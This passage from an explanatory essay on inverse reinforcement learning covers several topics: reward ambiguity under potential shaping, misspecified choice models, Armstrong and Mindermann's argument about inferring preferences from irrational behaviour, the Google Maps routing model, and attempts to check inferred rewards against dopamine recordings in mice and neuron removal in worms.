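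Estimating percentages like these takes many observations. With only a few, an observer can use Ramachandran and Amir's method from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which combines prior beliefs about rewards with evidence from choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the observer thinks gaps of −1, 0 and 1 in favour of tea are equally likely. He sees her pick tea three times and coffee once. The softmax rule gives the probability of those choices under each gap, and Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities of the gaps to 8, 34 and 58 per cent respectively. If she picks tea 73 times in 100, a gap of 1 becomes nearly 60,000 times as probable as no gap.

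Choices can't change the relative probability of two reward functions that predict the same behaviour. If an observer starts out thinking that two drinks are twice as likely to have values of 1 and 0 as values of 101 and 100, he will still think so after watching a million choices between them.

AI companies use the same rule when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of AI answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard version uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for two options. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against treating a model's raw score as an absolute measure of an answer's quality. Pooling people's choices adds another ambiguity, since a 73 per cent preference could mean that everyone wavers or that 73 per cent of people always prefer the same answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement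 Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the single score fitted to pooled choices depends on how the developers sampled and combined people's judgements, so it is not a neutral measure of human preference.

### Choices that lead to other choices

When one choice leads to another, the observer also has to make an assumption about how the person expects to choose later. Suppose a woman can turn into a street with two cafés or a street with one. Each café is worth 1 to her, $\beta$ is 1, and the walk is too short for discounting to matter. In Ramachandran and Amir's version of the softmax rule, she may make a mistake now but plans as if she will choose perfectly afterwards. Both streets are then worth 1 to her, so she takes each half the time.

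The other version counts the randomness in her later choices as well. The value of a state becomes

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The street with one café is still worth 1, but the street with two is worth 1.69, and she takes it two thirds of the time. This makes sense if small things she can't foresee, such as a queue, will affect her choice on the day, because two cafés give her a better chance of finding one that suits her. An observer who used the first rule to explain her choices would wrongly infer that the street with two cafés has an extra attraction of 0.69.

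Even with the right rule, the observer learns from her choices only how $Q(s,a)$ differs between actions. $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so her choices mix present and future reward. Cao and colleagues call separating the two the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

The best-known form of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

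$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the total discounted reward changes by

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each $\Phi$ term cancels with one in the next bracket, and the last one shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where she started, not on what she did. The value of every action in a state therefore changes by the same amount, $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, and the softmax rule gives the same probabilities as before.

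We can apply this to the earlier example of the woman passing two cafés, where coffee was worth 5 at the near café and 7 at the far one a step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. Now let $\Phi$ be 6 at the far café and 0 everywhere else.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Have coffee at the near café | 5 | 5 |
| Walk on | 0 | 5.4 |
| Have coffee at the far café | 7 | 1 |
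| Leave the far café without coffee | 0 | −6 |

Walking on to have the far coffee has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ under the original function and $5.4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 6.3$ under the shaped one. At the far café, the value of having coffee is 7 higher than that of leaving under both functions. Someone with the original function walks on because the far coffee is so good, while someone with the shaped function mainly likes the walk. If $\beta$ is 1, both people walk on 79 per cent of the time, and observing their choices could not distinguish them, however many mornings were observed.

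Cao and colleagues show how large the set of candidates is. Pick any numbers $v(s)$ as the values of the states. There is then exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy, $\pi$:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 free values, one for each state. Setting them all to zero gives the uninformative function mentioned earlier, which is the logarithm of each choice's probability, here divided by $\beta$.

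### Watching the same person somewhere else

Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate function gives the same result in the intended use. Suppose the near café raises its price, so its coffee is now worth 4 to the woman. Both functions in the table predict that she will walk on 91 per cent of the time, up from 79, so the observer doesn't need to know which is right.

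But suppose the far café closes, so walking on leads straight to her office. Under the original function, she gets 5 from the near café and nothing from walking on, so she almost always stops. Under the shaped function, walking on is worth 5.4, and she passes the only open café on 60 per cent of mornings. A machine that had inferred the wrong function would give her bad advice, although it had predicted her behaviour perfectly until the café closed.

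This prediction assumes that she gets the shaped reward for walking on, wherever it leads. The reward might instead depend on where she arrives. The bonus for reaching the far café would then disappear when the café closed, and shaping would do no harm. But the observer would have no evidence about the reward for walking on and arriving at the office, because he had never seen her do it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when reward can depend on the next state, the learned function is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently.

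The closure would also give the observer new evidence, since he could soon see whether she kept walking past the near café. A change in her discount factor would also provide evidence. If it fell to 0.7, walking on would have a value of 4.9 under the original function, and she would do it 48 per cent of the time. Under the shaped function, its value would be 6.1 and she would do it 75 per cent of the time. About a month of mornings would be enough to tell the two functions apart.

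Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the observer sees behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, he can recover the reward function up to a constant, provided it stays the same. If it changes, there may be no function that fits both sets of behaviour, and the observer would then at least know that one of his assumptions is wrong.

The size of the change in discount factor matters in practice. If the woman's discount factor fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, one reward function would predict that she walks 77.4 per cent of the time and the other 78.4 per cent. The theorem might still apply, but he would need to observe her for thousands of mornings to detect the difference, and small errors in estimating her policy would cause large errors in the inferred reward.

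In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose the environments in which to collect demonstrations. Their program first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it collects more in the environment that should add the most information. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. This could suit a robotics laboratory where changing an object's weight is easy but a skilled operator's time is expensive. The method's guarantees assume that the analyst knows the relevant features and the expert's rationality parameter. If the assumed parameter is wrong, the guarantees hold only with an additional error.

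A robot experiment by Fu and colleagues, described by Rawat and Rust, shows how much shaping can matter. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when it had learned from a method that doesn't separate reward from the way the body moves. When the researchers' method included a separate shaping term, the ant could use the learned reward to develop a new crawling gait. Their proof that the method recovers the true reward applies only when the outcome of each action is certain and reward depends on the state alone.

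### The same equations in economics

Economists had already derived the same equations. In 1987, Rust modelled the randomness as the effect of things the observer can't see, which gave both the softmax rule and the equation for $V(s)$ that makes the street with two cafés worth more. Ziebart and colleagues reached nearly the same model in 2010 by considering the many policies that accumulate the same feature totals as an expert. They chose the most random of these, to avoid assuming any pattern that the data didn't require, and that policy also follows the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust note that another team derived this model again in 2024, from the economists' starting point.

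The analyst guesses a weight for each feature, computes the values and policy that follow from those weights, and works out how much of each feature that policy would accumulate. The analyst then raises a feature's weight if the expert accumulates more of it than the model does, lowers it if the expert accumulates less, and repeats these steps until the totals match. The final weights are the ones that make the expert's observed choices most probable, so an economist fitting the same model by maximum likelihood would get the same answer.

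Economists ran into the same ambiguity. Hotz and Miller described it in 1993 and Rust in 1994, before Ng and colleagues named potential shaping. Economists usually deal with it by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In the café example, an economist might set the rewards for walking on and for leaving without coffee to zero. This rules out the shaped function, so the observed choices imply the original one.

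Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If the woman likes the walk, the model still fits her choice every morning perfectly, and the mistake appears only when the far café closes. Hao and colleagues face the same choice when they transfer a reward to a new environment. They fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, because otherwise the reward has no definite value.

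The assumption is sometimes justified. Lee and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, studied people reading serialised fiction, who could stop after any episode. Someone who stops pays nothing and gets nothing more from the story, so zero is a reasonable reward for stopping. Fixing that reward at zero let the researchers separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next. Such an option would be harder to find for a person's life as a whole, since she can't step outside it and receive a reward of zero.

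### Predicting routes without finding the true reward

The Google Maps model shows that the method can predict well despite these difficulties. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues compared the model's routes with those from an existing method, which picked the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

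The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is the relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The share of exact matches rose from 43 to 50 per cent for driving worldwide, and from 45 to 56 per cent for two-wheelers such as mopeds, which the researchers tested in a smaller set of cities. On a measure that gives credit for partly overlapping routes, the improvement for driving worldwide was only about 4 per cent.

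Much of this improvement came from learning about particular roads. In nine test cities, the older method matched 42.7 per cent of drivers' routes exactly. A neural network using general properties of roads, such as distance and speed limit, raised this to 46.3 per cent. Adding a separate number for each road segment raised it to 50.3 per cent. Some of the segments' numbers may reflect real preferences for things the map doesn't record, such as a pretty street, but others do not.

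In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. The reward compensated for the mistake in the map and didn't necessarily mean that drivers liked the road. If someone corrected the map but kept the reward, the model would favour the road too much. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' true preferences.

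Shaping is undetectable here too. Suppose a driver gets a bonus for every metre she climbs and an equal penalty for every metre she descends. The total depends only on the difference in height between her starting point and her destination. Since that is the same for every route, she would choose the same routes as someone who didn't care about hills. Google can give both drivers directions without telling them apart, but it would need to tell them apart to recommend where to live.

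The route data also did little to show which choice rule is right. Using the same kind of reward function, the researchers compared Ramachandran and Amir's rule, the maximum-entropy rule, and a mixture that assumes random choices for the next few turns and the best route after that. A method that assumed no randomness matched 46.8 per cent of drivers' routes in the nine cities, less than any of these three, so drivers evidently don't behave like the cat. The three rules matched 49.9, 50.1 and 50.3 per cent respectively, even though they can imply different rewards for the same choices.

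## When people do not choose rationally

A woman vows at breakfast to skip dessert, and at dinner she eats it. She may care about her health and plan badly, or she may love dessert and have made the vow only to please her doctor. An observer who assumes the softmax rule has already decided how her choices relate to her rewards. If he doesn't know that rule, he has one thing he can observe, her policy $\pi$, and two that he can't:

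$$\pi = p(R)$$

Here $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, mistakes included.

Both explanations can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose dessert gives her a pleasure of 5 at dinner and later does harm of 8 to her health, and she counts future pleasure and harm at half their size. At breakfast both are in the future, so dessert is worth $0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 8 = -1.5$ and she vows to skip it. At dinner the pleasure is immediate, so dessert is worth $5 - 0.5 \times 8 = 1$ and she eats it. Alternatively, suppose she counts the future in full but the harm is only 2 to her, and the doctor's approval makes the vow worth 1. Dessert is then worth $5 - 2 = 3$ at both meals, so she makes the vow for the approval and eats the dessert, and neither is a mistake.

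A helper would have to act differently in the two cases. If she cares about her health, each dessert leaves her 3 worse off, so the helper should keep cake out of the house. If she loves dessert, each one leaves her 3 better off, so the helper should order it and stop mentioning the vow.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the woman's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. Because this planner ignores the reward, her behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

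Watching her in more environments helps when the choice rule is known, but it doesn't help here. The problem remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid it either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the observer still needs an assumption about how her answers relate to her wants.

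They also adapt an earlier result about how much a helper could lose through this ignorance. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose serving cake is worth either 1 or −1 to the woman, and withholding it is worth the opposite. A helper that chooses wrongly gets −1 instead of 1, so it loses 2. A helper that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so it loses 1 whichever reward function is right, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller loss.

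### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. On this measure, some of the simplest explanations of the woman's behaviour are useless or harmful to a helper:

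| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores reward and follows her actual policy | 0 for everything | Nothing, since no outcome matters to her |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Help her to make the vow and break it every day |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing whatever she was about to do |

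To see why these pairs are so simple, write $K$ for the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit her behaviour can get her policy from them with one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

$$K(p, R) \geq K(\pi) - c$$

Here $c$ is the length of a few lines of code. Conversely, a few lines can build each pair in the table from her policy, so each pair's complexity is at most about $K(\pi) + c$. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

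An analyst could ban these three pairs by hand, but another pair is more worrying. It reverses the sign of every reward in the explanation where she cares about her health, then adds a first step to the planner that reverses the signs back. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. But the reward function now gives dessert −5 and the harm to her health +8, so a helper that adopted it would push her to eat cake because it harms her health.

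Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is more complex than the pairs in the table. One reason is that a sensible explanation has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's planners would need to include that difference and thousands like it. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and the order of questions in a survey can change how people describe their own values.

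A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the work, objected that the proof in the first submission assumed a sensible explanation contains a lot of information beyond the policy, and that it set no upper limit on the constant $c$. If $c$ is large, very many pairs count as nearly the simplest, so it means little that the degenerate ones are among them. The reviewer found the authors' reply about the assumption convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any human data.

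Other critics attack the conjecture directly. They argue that the complexity of a sensible explanation matters only if the explanation is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If the woman's behaviour comes from a brain that weighs rewards and makes characteristic mistakes, the shortest program might be a description of those rewards and mistakes. The pairs in the table would then need that program plus a few extra lines, so simplicity would slightly favour the sensible explanation. These critics also think the argument would count equally against using simplicity in physics. A physicist could describe the whole history of the universe with no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of physics.

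This reply is good against the conjecture but weaker against the explanation with reversed signs. A physicist always uses the laws and the initial conditions together, so two minus signs that cancel out don't matter. A helper takes the reward function out of the pair and combines it with its own planner, so the minus signs no longer cancel. Program length may not reveal which version is reversed, because the choice of sign is partly a convention. For example, engineers who work with costs instead of rewards use planners that look for the lowest number.

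The shortest program for her behaviour might also have no separate part for reward. Some of what she does may be habit or a direct response to a cue. Researchers would then have to decide which parts of the program to treat as her wants and which as her mistakes, and they couldn't decide that just by preferring short programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and which he can't get from behaviour alone. For example, he might assume that people who say they regret something usually mean it. If the woman complains every morning about last night's dessert, this assumption favours the explanation that she cares about her health.

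### When the assumptions are nearly right

In practice, observers make assumptions about the people they watch, and wrong assumptions can lead them to infer the wrong preferences. Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, collected examples of this. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, an observer whose model doesn't allow for forgetting may infer that he likes resetting them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a similar difficulty in games with a partner, where the value of an action can depend on how the player expects the partner to respond, even when the player's preferences stay the same.

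Their most detailed case is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The work gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her a reward of $R$, and each day of delay brings a tiny penalty. She does the task on the last day, whereas a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all.

The woman who counted everything in the future at half its size would do the same. Working today would cost her 1 and bring $0.5R$, while working tomorrow seems to cost only 0.5 and bring the same $0.5R$. On every day before the last, waiting until tomorrow therefore looks better by almost 0.5. On the last day she works if $0.5R$ is more than 1, so if she finishes, $R$, the value she places on finishing, must be more than 2.

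Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with two models of Alice. One assumed that she chose well apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability that she cared less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of $R$ went back to roughly where it had started, because the model now explained the whole sequence as noise. The other model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to the immediate present, and never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

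Testing a model by its predictions may not expose this kind of error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal, it may predict less accurately than the model that is completely wrong about her motive. They admit that a closer look at how she works might reveal the goal. But they point out that simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammar, although linguists had good reasons to think that grammar was closer to the truth.

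Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions are harmless under the standard choice rules. If the observer assumes that people always choose perfectly, any deviation can mislead him. If he assumes the softmax rule, he will still correctly identify the best behaviour for anyone who takes the best action most often and every action sometimes, whatever the exact probabilities. If only the rationality parameter is wrong, he will also rank all policies correctly. But the rule will still mislead him about a woman who cares about her health and eats dessert on most evenings, because the action she takes most often is not the best one for her.

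Errors in the discount factor can matter more. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward function, but left the question for later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that it may not. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for functions that rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

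For example, suppose a woman can pay 885 now for something that will be worth 1,000 to her one step later, and her discount factor is 0.89. Buying is worth $-885 + 0.89 \times 1000 = 5$ and not buying is worth 0, so with a rationality parameter of 1 she buys 99.3 per cent of the time. An observer knows the price and sees how often she buys, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. He infers the future reward $y$ by solving $-885 + 0.9y = 5$ and gets 988.9, which is only about 1 per cent too low. But if a helper later learned her true discount factor and kept his estimate, it would value the purchase at $-885 + 0.89 \times 988.9$, or about −4.9, and turn down something she almost always buys.

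The small error matters because the decision depends on a small difference between two large amounts. Many important decisions have this form, including whether to take out a mortgage or go back to college. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be a good result. Skalse and Abate prove that there is also no guarantee when the small error is about where actions lead, as with the wrongly marked private road in Nottingham.

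These theorems describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer with good reason to rule out most reward functions beforehand might do much better, but warn against ruling out the true one by accident. They still think guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult, since no model of human behaviour will ever be completely right.

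### Mistakes that reveal more

Random lapses help to show how strong a preference is, and a systematic bias can do the same if the observer knows what it is. Suppose he knows that dessert gives the woman a pleasure of 5, and wants to know how much she minds the harm to her health, $H$. If she plans perfectly and skips dessert, he learns only that $H$ is more than 5, so it could be 6 or 600. Now suppose he knows that she gives future pleasures and harms half the weight of immediate ones. At breakfast both are in the future, so her sincere vow to skip dessert still shows that $H$ is more than 5. At dinner the pleasure is immediate and the harm is not, so she eats the dessert only if $5 - 0.5H$ is positive. When she eats it, he also learns that $H$ is less than 10.

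Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many kinds of bias can make people's behaviour more informative about their reward function than perfectly rational behaviour would be. They simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave each simulated person one departure from rational planning, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or overestimating their control over events. A program given the exact bias then estimated the reward function from up to 30 actions. Seven of the eight departures, including softmax noise, had at least one setting at which the program learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

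They got a similar result with simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching the short-sighted drivers gave the observer program about half the information it needed to identify the right reward function out of four, while watching the others gave it less than 1 per cent.

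But Chan and colleagues also found that an observer with the wrong model could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept his initial beliefs. In one of their examples, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who thinks she is rational apart from random noise will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

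In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed random noise. When a simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, even modelling her with the wrong kind of short-sightedness, a low discount factor, was better than assuming noise. This is somewhat reassuring after Skalse and Abate's theorems, because an observer can do reasonably well on average even where the worst case is terrible. However, the observer needed a precise model of the bias to get the extra information that a biased person provides beyond what a rational one would.

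The researchers used simulations partly because they couldn't have checked their answers on real people. Nobody has an independent record of a volunteer's true reward function, and to infer one, an experimenter would have to assume which biases the volunteer had. So the study shows how much an observer could learn if they knew the planner, but not how they could identify it. Real people also have many biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

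One way to infer reward from imperfect choices is to assume how a person's mistakes change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who chooses badly because she is still finding out what she likes, such as a newcomer trying the local cafés. The observer sees what she does but not how much she enjoys it, and assumes that she will learn to choose well, so her later choices are a better guide to her preferences than her early ones. This assumption is reasonable for cafés, but it is dangerous to make about addiction and would be a mistake for a woman who has broken the same vow every evening for ten years.

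### How people read one another

People infer each other's wants every day, and they often agree about them. Most of the woman's friends, for example, would probably agree about what she wants when it comes to dessert. If behaviour is compatible with any reward function, this agreement needs explaining.

Collette and colleagues studied how people do a task of this kind in a brain scanner. The 43 participants first ranked ten foods. They then watched other players choose between pairs of foods until they knew what each player liked. One player had tastes close to the participant's and another had very different tastes. Next, the participants watched each player use three slot machines. The machines gave out the same three foods with different odds, and the participants never saw which food came out. In each session they watched the player make 100 choices and made 50 of their own, knowing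 that they would get to eat a food from one of the machines they chose.

Copying the player with similar tastes would work, but copying the other player would lead to the wrong food. The participants found their own best machine about equally often in both cases. But they made more mistakes after watching the player with different tastes, choosing their worst machine more often and the middle one less often. Someone who reversed that player's ranking would have chosen the middle machine just as often, since it stays in the middle. A model in which participants worked out each machine's odds fitted their choices better than models of several kinds of imitation, including one that allowed for copying in reverse.

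The brain scans supported the same conclusion. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, in the upper middle of the frontal lobe, tracked how much the chosen machine was worth to the player, even when his tastes were the opposite of the participant's. Participants whose activity more closely tracked the values of the player with opposite tastes also tended to choose better for themselves, with a correlation of 0.39.

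This is good evidence that people can reason backwards from choices, but the participants had an easier problem than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. When the participants watched the slot machines, they already knew the player's reward function and assumed he was trying to get the foods he liked, so they only had to infer a fact about the machines. Even in the earlier stage, when they learned his tastes, they had to assume that he picked the foods he preferred.

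These assumptions were correct because the experimenters had designed the player to fit them. The participants believed they were watching a real person by live video, but the player was a computer program that learned which machines gave its preferred foods and chose between them by the softmax rule. If the program had been designed to seek its least preferred foods, its choices would have looked just as orderly, and the participants would have drawn the wrong conclusions about every machine except perhaps the middle one. Experimenters could test how far people depend on such assumptions by giving the player an unfamiliar bias without telling the participants.

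Armstrong and Mindermann think that people must share assumptions about one another that they didn't learn from observation. These assumptions plausibly come from having similar brains. A person has some idea of what she wants and how she fails to get it, and she can use that as a model for others. Someone who has vowed to skip dessert and then eaten it will easily recognise the same lapse in a friend. A machine has no such experience, so its designers would have to supply the assumptions or find a way for it to learn them from people's judgements.

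Shared assumptions can explain why people agree about what someone wants, but they give less reason to think those people are right. The woman's friends may all think she secretly wants to be healthy because that is what they would want. People are also bad at noticing their own biases, which limits how well they can use themselves as a model of others. And it is much harder to check whether someone's choice was a mistake by her own standards than to check a guess about what she will do next.

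Collette and colleagues scanned the observers, who might learn more by looking inside the person they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which two exactly opposite reward functions lead to the same move. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he will.

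If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read her code to see whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bet when she expected to win or when she expected to lose. They would still have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represented that chance. Signals in a human brain have no such labels, so researchers would first need to work out what each one represents.

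## Checking inferred rewards against brain recordings

The most direct way to check an inferred reward is to compare it with a signal from the same animal's brain. In 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech tried this with recordings of mice that had no task.

Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) made the recordings at Harvard for *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*. They put 14 mice in a dark, empty arena with no food. A depth camera filmed the mice, and software divided their movements into 37 common types, such as rearing up, turning or grooming, which the researchers call syllables. A typical syllable lasts 0.4 seconds. An optical fibre measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum.

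Dopamine rose briefly during almost every syllable, by about as much as when a mouse found an unexpected chocolate chip. You couldn't tell which syllable the mouse was performing from the size of the rise. But after an unusually large rise, the mouse used that syllable more over the next several minutes, and its choice of what to do next became less predictable for a few seconds.

Markowitz and colleagues then used light to stimulate dopamine fibres for a quarter of a second most times a mouse performed a chosen syllable. They set the light to release about as much dopamine as a natural rise. Only some mice responded, but those that did used the syllable more, and kept doing so after the stimulation stopped. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes this as strong support for the view that dopamine trains behaviour from moment to moment, even without an obvious reward.

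The Harvard team also built a simulated learner. Its state was the current syllable, its action was choosing the next one, and its reward was the dopamine the real mice had released. The learner learned to prefer much the same transitions between syllables as the mice did.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used this model in reverse to infer rewards from behaviour. The program analysed which syllable followed which in 159 sequences of behaviour made up of ten syllables, without using the dopamine data. It inferred a distribution of rewards for each transition, because dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine.

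### How much a correlation of 0.3 shows

The squared correlation is 0.09, so the inferred rewards account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in average dopamine. That is still interesting, because the program was given only behavioural data. But Markowitz and colleagues had already found that mice tended to use a syllable more if it came with more dopamine. Any method that gives higher rewards to common behaviour would therefore probably find some correlation. A useful control would be to correlate dopamine directly with how often the mice made each transition.

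Wu and colleagues also report that the inferred distributions resembled the dopamine distributions in shape. This is weaker evidence because they already knew that dopamine's distribution is skewed, so they chose a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to either side. It matched dopamine better than a symmetrical curve did. They describe the known skew as leftward and the recorded distributions as often skewed rightward, but the curve can fit both. The recorded distributions also often had several peaks, which a skew-normal curve can't reproduce.

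It is also hard to see how behaviour could reveal the spread of a reward. An animal that cares only about average reward behaves the same whether the reward is steady or variable. The program could infer a spread only because it modelled the mice as cautious. In its standard setting, it scored each course of action by the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal that chose a reliable goal over a variable one in nine runs out of ten. The program correctly inferred which goal was variable. However, an animal would also avoid a goal that was worse on average.

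The brain may represent this spread across differently tuned dopamine neurons, which a single fibre can't tell apart because it measures their combined output. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a finding by Dabney and colleagues that different dopamine neurons in mice are tuned to different parts of the range of possible rewards.

The correlation also depends on which reward function the program returns, since potential shaping gives many functions that fit the same choices. Imagine a mouse with three syllables and a discount factor of 0.9, whose dopamine is exactly equal to its reward. Shaping with $\Phi = 3$ for rearing and 0 for the others gives a second function that predicts the same behaviour:

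| Transition | Reward, equal to dopamine | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rear, then groom | 1 | −2 |
| Rear, then run | 0 | −3 |
| Groom, then rear | 0 | 2.7 |
| Groom, then run | 1 | 1 |
| Run, then rear | 1 | 3.7 |
| Run, then groom | 0 | 0 |

A program that returned the first function would give a correlation of 1 with dopamine, and one that returned the second would give 0.21. So when a program gives a correlation of 0.3, the true reward could still match dopamine perfectly, or the 0.3 could come mostly from the assumptions the program used to choose between functions. Wu and colleagues accept that their method finds a reward compatible with the behaviour, which may not be the true one.

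The Harvard simulation largely avoids this problem because it predicts behaviour from dopamine, and equivalent reward functions predict the same behaviour. But like the later study, it assumes that dopamine is the reward and not a prediction error. Markowitz and colleagues chose the reward version after comparing how well the two fitted, but they note that some versions with an error signal are also consistent with their data.

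### Worms without a thermometer

Researchers can also test an inferred reward by removing neurons. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this with *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They kept worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, then tracked them for an hour on plates that were warmer at one end. The model described a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature and its rate of change as the worm moved. The researchers estimated each state's value from the worms' paths, then calculated rewards from those values.

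For fed worms, the best state was a steady 20°C. In colder places it was better to be warming up, and in hotter places it was better to be cooling down. For starved worms, 20°C was worse than the temperatures around it, and the rate of temperature change didn't matter. This makes sense if the fed worms had learned to associate 20°C with food and the starved worms had learned to associate it with the absence of food.

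The researchers then looked at worms that lacked a pair of neurons called AFD, which earlier recordings had shown to respond to changes in temperature. In these worms, the inferred value no longer depended on how fast the temperature was changing and just rose as the temperature fell. Removing another type of heat-sensing neuron, AWC, had no such effect. The method had therefore identified a quantity that the worms' nervous system uses.

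This supports the model's choice of states more than the rewards it inferred. Worms without AFD neurons moved towards the cold. They may have wanted to be colder, or they may have been unable to find the temperature they wanted. An observer who didn't know about the missing neurons would see only a preference for cold. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not record neural activity in these experiments, and suggest comparing it with inferred values as a next step.

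### Rats holding a lever

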